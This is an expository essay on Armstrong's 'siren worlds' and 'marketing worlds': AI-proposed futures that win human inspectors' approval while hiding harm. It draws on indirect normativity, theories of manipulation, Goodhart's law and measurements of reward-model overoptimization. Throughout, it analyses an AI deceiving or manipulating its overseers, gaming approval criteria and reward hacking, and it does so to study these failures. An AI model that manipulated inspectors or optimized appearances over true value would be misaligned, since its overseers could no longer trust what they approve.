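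David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the adviser may be impossible. To compare the lives open to you, she would have to know what living each one is like, and some lives consist partly in not knowing about the others. One of his examples is an Amish person who has no idea what else society could offer her. An adviser who remembers many other ways of living can't learn what that is like by trying out life on an Amish farm. She could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but she would then have many clashing memories and no obvious way to weigh them. Sobel also worried that an adviser so superior to her ordinary self might view an ordinary human life the way people now view severe brain damage, and decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

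Connie Rosati's objection, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), is more about authority. People see a life from a perspective shaped by their own character, and someone might need a different character to appreciate some lives. If taking in all the information turned you into a very different person, it isn't clear why you should accept that person's verdict about what is good for you.

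These objections apply to the ideal, not to ordinary improvements, since Fred is the same man after somebody tells him about box B. But deciding on a whole future seems closer to the case of Sobel's adviser than to Fred's, because the operators have to compare ways of life they have never tried. Somebody also has to decide what the operators learn and in what order. If the oracle decides, it can aim at their better-informed approval just as it aimed at their ordinary approval.

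### Asking someone who has had time to think

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), the proposal that inspired Armstrong's argument, has a judge who never talks to the AI. It takes up what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which an AI aims at whatever a hypothetical process for working out what is good would conclude.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* outlines the method. It starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and puts that brain in a specified environment. The modelled person can then think about what is good for an enormously long time, with enormous computing power to help, and the result is a utility function. *Indirect decision theory* states the general idea as a definition:

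U(*w*) = how good I would judge the world *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI should then take the action *a* for which the expected value of U(*w*) is highest, given that it does *a*.

No computer could run the process, so the AI treats the result as unknown and acts on its best estimate, much as a chess player can judge that a position is winning without calculating every line.

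This has a large advantage over showing worlds to operators because the definition is fixed before the AI does anything, so the AI can't choose what the modelled person sees or persuade him. He also has time to notice that he forgot about food.

It doesn't guarantee that he gets the right answer. If he judges worlds by examining them, he is another inspector, with much more time but criteria still simpler than the worlds. If he works out general principles instead, any error in them becomes part of U, and a powerful AI would then look for worlds that score well because of the error. Christiano replies that his proposal never searched for good worlds, but this doesn't resolve Armstrong's worry, because the AI that pursues U would still search for them.

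Christiano claimed only that his proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He later also worried that an AI clever enough to gain power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that hypothetical people in such an odd situation might reach bad conclusions.

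In a later version he replaced the isolated thinker with people in possible real futures, whose AI protects them while they think. Each of them says what they want their own future to look like, which is more reasonable to ask of anyone than evaluating a very different world. But he noticed an odd problem. People in one of these futures might become wise enough to see that something in their past had gone badly wrong, and yet they might prefer to keep quiet, because if they said so, the AI would choose a different course and they would never exist.

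### Approval as a veto

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper proposes an earlier plan of the same indirect kind. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. In his later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control.

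The plan might work as designed and still harm people. Yudkowsky therefore considered whether the programmers should appoint a Last Judge, one person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome before anyone made it irrevocable and return a single bit, 1 or 0.

Yudkowsky's plan also uses approval, but as a check. When approval is the target, the AI chooses proposals because people will approve them. The AI in his plan aims at humanity's improved wishes and ignores what would please the judge. If the programmers made a mistake, the outcome might be awful, but it would not have been designed to look good. The judge would act like a checksum, which is good at catching accidental errors.

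Yudkowsky wanted programmers to use the veto rarely. He wrote that they may have an off switch but not a steering wheel. He would allow them perhaps three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, because choosing among three options takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 yes-or-no decisions. He was very reluctant to let them go through sixteen, which would be 4 bits. Someone who picked the best-looking of a billion worlds would exert about 30 bits of influence.

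His reason for stopping early was that a failed first try shows something is wrong with the whole approach. To see how quickly this matters, suppose there are 10,000 projects like this one, of which 9,000 are sound and always produce good worlds, while 1,000 are broken and always produce bad ones. The judge passes 90% of good worlds and 20% of bad ones, and a project that fails tries again.

| Try | Sound projects that pass | Broken projects that pass | Broken share of those that pass |
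|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8,100 | 200 | 2% |
| Second | 810 | 160 | 16% |
| Third | 81 | 128 | 61% |

The judge is equally careful each time, but most sound projects pass on the first try, so with each round a larger share of the projects that come back are broken. A broken project will eventually pass if its programmers keep resubmitting it. By the third try, a project that passes is more likely to be broken than sound. The programmers can avoid this only by finding and fixing what went wrong before they try again, which is more or less what Yudkowsky told them to do.

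Inside CEV as well, he wanted much more certainty and agreement before acting on a positive instruction than before listening to a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes they have. But before he finished the paper, he had come to doubt that such rules belonged in the starting design.

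A veto can also stop a good future, since even an excellent one could disgust and frighten people today, as the twenty-first century would have disgusted and frightened Benjamin Franklin. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the judge looks into the future and sees weeping, bereft parents whose infants an AI has turned into strange new minds, along with sage philosophical justifications for the change, and has to decide whether this is a reason to shut everything down. Yudkowsky thought he would get at least one of ten such questions wrong.

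If the judge wrongly rejects a proposed future, humanity stays where it was, apart from any harm from the delay. That makes an overcautious judge easier to accept, but the judge still has to be able to recognise a bad world, and Yudkowsky expected the role to be hard to set up safely.

Ten years later, Yudkowsky commented on Armstrong's post that the problem of siren worlds was why he had never considered it viable to define good by what a human would think of a world seen through a "defined window process". The Last Judge also looks through a window, but Yudkowsky's AI would not choose an outcome for how it looks through it, whereas Armstrong's oracle would design even its first world to appeal to the judge.

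## Worlds that hide harm and worlds built to impress

Armstrong distinguishes siren worlds, which hide great harm behind an irresistible surface, from marketing worlds, which a search has optimised only to win approval. Nobody has deliberately hidden harm in a marketing world, but it may still be a terrible place, because the search did not optimise for anything outside the inspection criteria. The table compares both kinds of world with a eutopia.

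| World | Apparent value | True value | Harm hidden on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren world | Very high | Very low | Yes |
| Marketing world | As high as the search can make it | Anything from good to terrible | No |
| Eutopia | Anything from repellent to very attractive | High | No |

These labels can overlap, because "eutopia" describes how good a world is and "marketing world" describes what a search optimised it for. The world that pleased inspectors most could also be good for the people in it. Armstrong thinks this is unlikely, since being good and seeming good are different targets. A search could also find a siren world that nobody designed, and that world would hide its harm just as well.

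### How an inspector comes to love a siren world

Armstrong says a hostile designer might use crude methods, such as filling the siren world with coloured flashes if a series of them could hack a human brain. But he expects that a method relying on the inspector's own thinking would work on him and many other LessWrong readers.

The inspector first finds the world strange, mistaken and rather frightening, but suspects there is more to it. As she looks further, she starts to see patterns, and she seems to be learning about goodness itself as well as about this world. What she sees supports her ideas about a worthwhile life, including half-formed ones and some she didn't know she had. It also prompts her to invent thought experiments, and further exploration confirms her conclusions. Each time she has a doubt, what she finds further convinces her that the AI understands what she values. She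 could happily explore for years without finding the suffering, which is hidden in a part of the design too complex for any human to understand.

This feels the same as learning something true, so the inspector experiences it as growing insight. Her ideas fit together better, and her objections turn out to have answers. These are normally decent signs that a person is right. A physicist whose theory passes test after test has good reason to trust it, because nobody arranged the results to please him. The designer of a siren world, however, predicted the inspector's doubts and put the answers where she would look for them.

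If every doubt she raises is resolved, she should become more suspicious. Suppose that a real eutopia would resolve each doubt 80% of the time, since real societies have unsolved problems, while a siren world would resolve every doubt. After 20 doubts, a eutopia would have a perfect record only about 1% of the time (0.8^20 ≈ 0.012). A perfect record therefore multiplies the odds of a siren world by about 87. If she first put the chance of a siren world at one in a thousand, she should now put it at about 8%. But a designer who expected this reasoning would leave a few doubts unresolved.

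Yudkowsky described something similar in *Eutopia is Scary*, five years before Armstrong's post and with no AI involved. He was trying to write a story set in a better world where he would feel out of place, so whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. The world had no textbooks, for example, and discussing science in public was as rude as giving away the end of a film. He found the result so seductive that he had to work hard to resist it. He began to think that abolishing textbooks might be a good idea, and that personal competition, which would once have appalled him, might be a legitimate motive.

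This is one man's account of what he imagined, and his new opinions may have been right. But he came to like ideas he had chosen because they offended him. He suspected that the danger is greatest when a world fits one person too well. A designer who had studied the inspector could build such a world.

### The ruler with puppets

A search for worlds that win approval would favour the same kinds of seduction, because they work on inspectors. To show why this could be bad for the inhabitants, Armstrong imagines a contest between two superintelligences. One rules over happy people and mostly leaves them alone. The other rules over human-like puppets and can make them do anything and appear to feel anything, without outside observers being able to tell that it is in control. An observer then ranks both worlds on a scale that both rulers know about, and Armstrong asks which will score higher.

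The ruler with puppets cannot lose. Let X(*b*) be the score that the observer gives to the inhabitants' outward behaviour *b*, and let F be the set of behaviours that free, happy people might actually choose. The puppets can behave in any way at all, including every way in F, so:

max X(*b*) over all *b* ≥ max X(*b*) over *b* in F

The two rulers tie only if free people happen to behave in a way that gets the highest possible score.

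Suppose the observer counts how many inhabitants tell a visitor that they are happy. Even in a very good society, some people are grieving or have a headache, so the free world might score 97% while the puppet world scores 100%. If the observer comes to distrust perfect scores and rewards a realistic rate of complaints instead, the puppets will complain at that rate.

The argument only works for scales that measure outward signs of happiness. If the observer had a measurement that only real happiness could satisfy, the second ruler would have to make its puppets happy to win. Brain scans might help, but nobody knows exactly which facts about a brain make a person happy, so nobody knows what the scan would have to show. The argument also depends on some conflict between a high score and the other things people value. If free people already got the top score, searching for high scores would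 not favor puppets.

Liberty probably conflicts with a high score, because free people are unpredictable and some of what they do will lower it. A search that ranks worlds only by score will therefore tend to favour worlds whose inhabitants have little freedom but appear to have as much as the inspectors want to see. For example, if the inspectors ask whether people can criticise the government, such a world will include some critics for them to meet.

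Sincerity has the same problem. Armstrong says that people in a real eutopia wouldn't keep announcing their happiness in case somebody was watching. A woman's statement that she is happy is evidence only if she would have said something else had she been unhappy. In a marketing world she says it because inspectors like to hear it, so her statement doesn't help anyone find out whether she is happy.

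People have staged inspections like this without AI. Before a Red Cross visit to the Theresienstadt ghetto in June 1944, the SS deported about 7,500 prisoners to Auschwitz so that the ghetto would look less crowded, and made others paint houses and plant gardens. The delegates followed a planned route, and the one from the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote a favourable report. This was a small siren world, since the SS hid the harm on purpose. But unlike Armstrong's puppets, its inhabitants had minds of their own, so a delegate who had managed to talk to one of them alone and in safety might have learned the truth.

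### Can true statements manipulate?

Armstrong's oracle could manipulate its operators even though it tells them nothing false. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people can manipulate each other with the truth. For example, if I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about real crashes that happened recently.

An oracle has to show the operators something first, so it can't avoid influencing them, but this doesn't excuse every way it might influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the example of a man on a crowded subway train to answer a similar defence of people who deliberately frame other people's choices. The man is bound to bump into other passengers, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

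Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. On one account, it bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does when it makes them want a drink. Armstrong's coloured flashes would count as manipulation on this account, but the rest of his siren world would not, because the inspector may be thinking very hard about what she sees. A related view fits her case better. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, so that their own reasoning leads them astray.

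Another account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers the siren world, since the inspector doesn't know what its designer wants or how the tour is affecting her. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are easy to notice. Some AI researchers still use a version of this account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users toward an objective that is hidden from them. A marketing world would probably not count under this definition. The operators know its objective is approval because they asked for it, although they don't know which features of the world are influencing them.

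On the trickery account, manipulators get people to have beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the proper standards. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls it the most influential account, though he thinks it fails. Robert Noggle's early version also applied to attention, which falls short if too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice. The siren world then counts as manipulation even if every statement about it is true, because the inspector spends years on her philosophical insights and no time on the victims. Supporters disagree about whether the manipulator has to regard the resulting state of mind as faulty or whether it only has to be faulty. A marketing world more easily counts as manipulation on the second view.

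On the pressure account, a manipulator penalizes refusal, as in emotional blackmail, but stops short of coercion. This account fits Armstrong's worlds least well, because the operators can usually reject a proposal without losing anything. But they may be desperate, or the oracle may offer them only dreadful alternatives. The political scientist William Riker used the word "heresthetic" for tactics that arrange a situation so that you can win, such as redrawing voting districts. An oracle that chooses the options can do this without changing anyone's mind.

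### A marketing world that nobody intended

All these accounts are easier to apply when somebody means to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues wanted a way to discuss AI systems that manipulate people without their designers' intending it, and they consider four components:

- **Incentive:** The behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** People can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
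- **Covertness:** People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** People are worse off than they would otherwise have been.

A siren world with a hostile designer has all four, at least if "reward" includes the designer getting what it wants. But most of the harm falls on the future inhabitants, not on the inspectors whom the designer manipulates.

A marketing world has the incentive, because the search scores worlds by approval. It is somewhat covert and may be harmful. Whether there is intent depends on the result in question. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition from Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A search with a good model of the inspectors could meet all these conditions for their approval, but it would not meet them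 for the suffering in the world, which doesn't raise its score and which it may not represent at all. A hostile designer would intend both the approval and the suffering.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a smaller case of the same kind. An algorithm tests different versions of a website and keeps the ones that make people buy more. The resulting website may have features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. We could decide that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that it does and the algorithm is doing something other than manipulation.

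Klenk has suggested that a manipulator is someone who doesn't care whether their method of influence reveals any reasons to do what they want. This seems to fit a marketing world best, because the search keeps a feature if inspectors respond to it, whether or not it is a good reason to approve of the world. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions a legal alternative, asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. By that standard, people who ask a powerful search for whatever they will like most could be responsible for what they get.

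How operators understand manipulation also affects which precautions they take. If they think of it as hostile intent, they may test the oracle for secret goals. These tests could expose the designer of a siren world, but a search that produces marketing worlds would pass because it has no secret goals.

### Learning or being reshaped

Armstrong's inspector ends her tour with different values from the ones she started with. People often change their values for the better when they learn something, so the change doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. In the discussion under his post, Armstrong described the challenge as defining which changes are legitimate.

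One participant hoped that people could escape siren worlds by making their values more self-consistent. Armstrong replied that humans are very vulnerable to certain kinds of seduction, and that some AIs might be equally vulnerable to different tricks. He also thought that consistent values could be unstable in social situations, because others can reward people for changing them. For instance, a powerful being might refuse to trade with anyone who held a particular value.

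The problem came up again in the comments on Armstrong's later post *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019). One participant asked whether anybody could sit through a ten-year lecture without their values changing. Another thought the lecture would mainly affect instrumental values, the things people want as a means to something else. The reply was that people often have no values on a question until someone puts it to them. They then form values that can depend on how the question was worded, and they stick to those values.

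The example was a well-known 1948 poll. Pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters. About 37% said yes when this question came first, but 73% said yes when pollsters had already asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters.

You could say that the order of the questions unduly influenced people's answers, or that the earlier question reminded them of fairness, which is a good reason to change your mind. If a two-question poll is this hard to classify, a long tour of a future world will be much harder.

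It seems better to ask the inspector beforehand whether she approves of her new values. Asking her afterwards doesn't help, because a thorough enough reshaping would also make her approve. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar idea for social networks, which could ask people how much time they would like to spend on the site next month and take the answer into account. But requiring approval in advance would also rule out some moral progress, since many men in 1850 would have refused to let anything persuade them that women should vote.

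Researchers have also tried to compare a person's changes with "natural shifts", the changes she would have undergone without the AI. Carroll and colleagues object that natural shifts aren't always good (people might become more polarised, for example), and that it's unclear what "without the AI" should mean. Inspections raise a further problem, because someone who never looked at the proposed world wouldn't have been misled by it but would also have learned nothing from it.

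Operators could at least check whether the order of the tour changed what the inspectors valued. They could have several groups explore the same world in different random orders, with no contact between groups until all had finished. If the groups came to value very different things, the order probably mattered more than the world did. If they all came to value the same new things, the order probably wasn't the cause, but the world might still contain tricks that worked on every group.

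### When a good future looks bad

Cautious operators who rejected every world that offended their present values would sometimes reject a good one, as the Last Judge would. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that a good future would disturb people today because it was better, not because it had a hidden flaw. He supports this by pointing to how strange the past now looks. A film from 1950 may show a man slapping a woman, and in the sixteenth century people set fire to cats for entertainment. Someone who enjoyed that would presumably find our objections strange.

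People who invent utopias tend to make them reassuring. Yudkowsky quotes George Orwell's complaint that the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels*, are dreary creatures who mostly want to avoid fuss. Yudkowsky realised that he had done something similar in his own serious proposals, where everything was voluntary and sober, with clearly lit exit signs and as little as possible to scare nervous people. He had been designing for approval, which is also what a search for marketing worlds would select for.

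*Visualizing utopia*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, describes a similar trade-off. A utopia that resembles the present with a few specific changes would be a clear improvement but wouldn't sound inspiring. A more radical utopia would sound closer to perfect, but also scarier.

A world is no more likely to be good because it frightens us. Yudkowsky says that "I shock you therefore I'm right" is one of the most annoying non sequiturs, and that only a very few discomforts come from things getting better. Armstrong's siren world looks frightening at first. It may more easily fool readers who have learned from Yudkowsky to expect that a good future will shock them before they understand it.

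A benevolent oracle might use a carefully arranged tour to persuade reluctant operators to accept a eutopia. Under several of the accounts above, this would count as manipulation even though the world was good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person manipulated.

### Contented inhabitants and horrified outsiders

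In a comment on *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Kaj Sotala distinguished two cases that people might call a hellworld, a world of very low value by human standards. In the first, the world conflicts with its inhabitants' own values and makes them suffer. Sotala thought this would be relatively easy to detect, since inspectors with a reasonable definition of suffering could check for an immense amount of it. In the second, the inhabitants don't suffer, but outsiders find their way of life hellish.

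His example of the second case was Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which the state breeds people for their jobs, conditions them from infancy to like their lives, and gives them a pleasant drug. Most of them think they are happy, but they have lost their individuality. Sotala doubted that this counts as a hellworld. Living there wouldn't seem worse than death to someone who had absorbed its values, so he would give it a low positive value. People might suffer terribly if the state forced them to adapt to such a system, but inspectors could look for that suffering too.

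The reply to Sotala was that a check for suffering might be impossible if a superintelligence had deliberately obscured the world. He didn't dispute this, and claimed only that the check seemed easier than working out human values first and then seeing whether the world satisfied them. His claim is plausible for a marketing world, where nobody is trying to hide the suffering, but a search for approval could still favour worlds where the suffering is out of sight. Another commenter imagined a world almost like ours, except that animals, young children and dying patients sometimes feel pain infinitely worse than anything on Earth. They can't describe it, so an inspector would miss it, because everyone who could be interviewed would be fine.

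Armstrong's puppets don't fit either of Sotala's cases. If they feel nothing, their world would pass a check for suffering, but it would contain no happiness either. Outsiders who knew this would have good reason to reject that world, but they couldn't learn it from the puppets' behavior.

Outsiders' reactions are a poor guide to whether a world is good. Huxley described a society that most of its inhabitants like but that horrifies a visitor, and Yudkowsky's eutopia might also horrify visitors from the present. It would help to know why the inhabitants are content. Huxley's state conditions children to like whatever lives it has planned for them, so their contentment is weak evidence that those lives are good. But parents and schools everywhere shape what children like, so the difference is partly one of degree. Inspectors who have spent years exploring a world might also find it hard to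 judge, because exploring it may have conditioned them to like it too.

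## What happens when the best-looking world is chosen

Armstrong uses the hostile oracle only to make it plausible that a terrible world could pass inspection. Once we grant that such worlds are possible, he says, we no longer need the oracle. Operators who searched every possible future for the one with the highest apparent value would eventually come across siren worlds, and if they stopped to inspect one, they would mistake it for a good world.

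A long enough search can produce what a skilled designer would without the designer's knowledge, just as a thief who tries all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit lock will open it without knowing the number. Suppose a program writes random descriptions of worlds and keeps whichever one the inspectors like best. The program itself contains no information about what they like. But if it writes enough descriptions, one will happen to settle each of the inspectors' doubts in the right order, and the program will keep that one.

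Armstrong himself raises the objection that it is probably easier for people to be happy than to look happy while suffering in secret. A siren world needs both its horrors and the machinery that hides them, so it should be more complicated than a good world that looks equally attractive. For example, suppose hiding the horrors requires 20 extra yes-or-no details to come out right, and each does so half the time. Random draws would then produce about a million attractive good worlds for every siren world, and operators who chose at random among the attractive worlds would very probably get a eutopia.

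The operators choose the single best-looking world, so a siren world's rarity doesn't protect them if it looks better than the million others. Armstrong also describes marketing worlds, which don't need a way to conceal anything because nobody set out to hide anything in them.

The objection is still partly right. A search that scores only appearances does not favour hidden suffering for its own sake, so the winning world will contain such harm only by accident or because it helps produce something the inspectors can see. For example, a world might rely on forced labour in places no inspector visits to maintain its beautiful cities. How bad the best-looking world is likely to be therefore depends on how appearances differ from reality, especially among the highest-ranked worlds.

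### Goodhart's law

Armstrong describes the problem as a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when policymakers try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the same categories and gives the example of someone who drafts basketball players on height alone.

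Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Height helps in basketball but is an imperfect guide to ability, so a coach who picks the tallest applicant also picks someone whose height overstates his talent. The player will probably be better than average but worse than the coach hoped. Manheim and Garrabrant say nobody can avoid this effect with an inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure reaches values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A coach who extrapolated from ordinary players would have greatly overestimated his ability.

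Adversarial Goodhart happens only when someone else has goals of their own. For example, once applicants know that the coach selects on height, some will lie about how tall they are.

In the causal form, someone also changes the measure without advancing the goal, but does so by acting on the measure directly, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Armstrong's ruler with puppets similarly produces the outward signs of happiness without making anyone happier.

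A siren world from a hostile oracle is an adversarial case, while a marketing world is mostly an extremal one. Inspectors learned what a good society looks like from real societies, which nobody had picked out of trillions of candidates for being the most impressive to inspectors.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of this scheme, argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional one doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The second objection matters here because, if the error were purely regressional, the chosen world would tend to be worse than its score suggested, but the operators would still do best by choosing the world with the highest score.

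### The best of a million worlds

We can check this with a small model. Let V be a world's true value, X the inspectors' error, and A = V + X its apparent value. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 in which about two-thirds of values lie between −1 and 1. Since V and X have the same distribution, they contribute equally, on average, to any given score:

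E[V | A = *a*] = *a*/2

If the operators inspect 100 worlds and choose the best-looking one, its apparent value will be about 3.5 and its true value about 1.8. If they inspect a million, the chosen world's apparent value will be about 6.9 and its true value about 3.4. In both cases the world they get is about half as good as it looks, but they still get a better one by searching more widely.

Now suppose one world in 100,000 is a siren, with an apparent value of 10 and a true value of −100. If the pool contains any sirens, one will be chosen, because ordinary worlds almost never score that high. The chance that a pool of *n* worlds contains at least one siren is 1 − 0.99999^*n*.

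| Worlds searched | Expected true value if there were no sirens | Chance that a siren wins | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.8 | 0.1% | +1.7 |
| 1,000 | +2.3 | 1% | +1.3 |
| 10,000 | +2.7 | 9.5% | −7 |
| 1,000,000 | +3.4 | over 99.99% | −100 |

The operators do best if they stop searching a little after 200 worlds, and if they search 2,500, they would have been better off not searching at all. They would have trouble noticing this from experience, because if many groups each searched 1,000 worlds, 99 groups in 100 would get a good world and could reasonably conclude that searching works.

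These results depend on what share of worlds are sirens, and nobody knows that share for real futures. If only one world in a billion were a siren, the best-looking of a million would have an expected true value of about +3.3, and the operators would have been right to search so widely. A wide search becomes dangerous when the number of worlds searched, multiplied by the share of sirens and the harm each would do, exceeds the small gains from extra searching.

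Operators who knew the whole model could avoid choosing a siren world. They would know that a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a siren, so they would rank such worlds last and choose one that scored 6 or 7. A reader later asked Armstrong whether people should respond to siren worlds by modelling everything they know about their own uncertainty and then optimising as usual. Armstrong agreed to a large extent, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful for whatever the modelling missed. His caution seems sensible, because the operators would need to know how appearances mislead at scores they have never seen.

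### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution. Adult height behaves like this, and nobody is ten times as tall as average. Wealth is different, because some people have many thousands of times the average. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows.

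Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when the errors in a measure have heavy tails. They start from the same equation, with apparent value equal to true value plus error, and ask about the average true value of everything that scores at least *t*. One of their theorems assumes the following:

- The true value V and the error X are independent, and V has a finite average.
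- X is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense: when two such errors add up to something huge, it is nearly always because one of them is huge.
- Extreme values of V are sufficiently rarer than extreme values of X.

As *t* rises without limit, the average true value of what passes then falls back to the average of everything:

E[V | V + X ≥ *t*] → E[V]

For example, let V be standard normal as before, but let the error exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for every *x* of 1 or more. The average true value across all worlds is 0. It rises to about 1.3 among worlds that score at least 3, so some selection helps. But it drops to about 0.3 among worlds that score at least 10, and to 0.03 among those that score at least 100. A score of 100 is almost entirely inspection error, so it gives the operators almost no information about the world's true value.

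Thin-tailed errors give the opposite result. If the true value V and the error X are independent, V has no upper limit, and the chance of an extreme error falls fast enough, then the average true value of the worlds that pass rises without limit as the required score rises. With normal errors, for instance, worlds that score at least 10 have an average true value of about 5.

The heavy-tailed theorem implies that choosing the best-looking world is no better than choosing one at random, though it doesn't imply that the result will be worse than average. This might be tolerable for an ordinary product, but a random possible world is probably worthless, since most ways of arranging matter contain nobody.

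*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a harsher conclusion in a similar model. If the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, then the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scorers, so a higher score in that group tends to mean a worse result on the goal. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak version of Goodhart's law.

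Selection can also fail when thin-tailed errors are not independent of a world's true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average out to zero for every true value. Inspectors judge very good and very bad worlds perfectly, but their judgements of middling worlds, with true values between −1 and 1, are noisy. A score of 10 could come from a world worth 10 or from a middling world that the inspectors overrated. Both are rare, but the overrated world is much less so. However high the operators set the bar, the average true value of the worlds that pass stays below 1.

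### Measurements on reward models

Developers already run a search much like this one when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model serves as the inspection criteria, and it always has some error.

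*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported an early set of measurements. Its experiments compared the score from a proxy reward model with a "gold" score, which stood in for what people really wanted. When training pushed the language model too far toward a high proxy score, the gold score began to fall. The paper cautions against extrapolating from this, because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. According to the paper, more capable systems might do so, and the trends it found could then break down.

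Kwa and colleagues then checked whether reward models have heavy tails. They tested two open reward models built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, both small by current standards. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments in one test and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model in another. The scores mostly followed a roughly normal distribution, although one plot was ambiguous. They also searched directly for very high scores, using a method for finding adversarial inputs, and found only modest ones.

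This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't explain the earlier result, because thin-tailed, independent errors should not make performance fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent, and that features that raise the reward undeservedly may also make answers worse. They acknowledge that a better search might still find heavy tails, since there were more than 10^2000 possible sequences to search.

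A sample can easily miss a rare problem. If one input in 100,000 were a siren, a sample of 30,000 would contain none about 74% of the time. The sample's histogram would then look normal, but a search wide enough to find a siren would still lead to a bad outcome.

### Goods that nobody put on the list

The errors described so far arise by chance, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason to expect errors in a particular direction. In their model, people care about several goods, and a machine pursues a goal that includes only some of them. People always prefer more of each good, each good has a minimum level, and resources are limited.

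Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, it will have driven every omitted good down to its minimum. The proof is that if an omitted good were still above its minimum, the machine could get a higher score by giving up a little of it and using the freed resources to increase a good on its list, so the state would not be final.

The result need not be terrible. In one of the paper's examples, a system recommends content, and its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and its designers tell it to increase only revenue and engagement. The total rises at first, reaching 20 when there are 5 units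 of each. But the system keeps going, and if none of the amounts can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. The total is then about 14.1, somewhat worse than at the start.

The second theorem shows, roughly, that optimising any incomplete goal will eventually push people's welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each extra unit of a good benefits people less than the last, as long as the resources needed for each unit don't shrink toward zero. The second is that at least one good left out of the goal can fall far enough.

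The well-being of future people plausibly meets the condition about how far a good can fall, because people can suffer, which means a world's well-being can be negative. Therefore, if the inspectors forget some good or can't measure it, the winning world will tend to be one that sacrifices it.

The theorems assume that the machine is free to trade one good for another and that nobody corrects it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people do better if the machine leaves the omitted goods exactly as they were, though it is hard to make a machine protect goods that nobody has listed. People can also do better by telling the machine at each stage to pursue what they currently care about most at the margin, and changing the goal before the trade-offs turn bad. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the machine might throw away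 an omitted good for almost no gain, the safest course in the model is to switch it off at once.

Armstrong's operators have no such second chance. They approve a complete world and the steps that lead to it, so they would discover that something good was missing only after the world existed. They could reduce the risk by approving one step at a time, but they might then give up futures they can't reach in small steps.

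### Is the best-looking world worse than an acceptable one?

One reader of Armstrong's post doubted that he had shown the best-looking world to be worse than one picked at random from all the worlds whose apparent value passes some threshold. The reader agreed that the world with the highest apparent value is probably not the one with the highest true value, but argued that it needn't be a bad one. If the inspection criteria are the operators' best estimate of what is good, the world that scores highest should still be their best bet.

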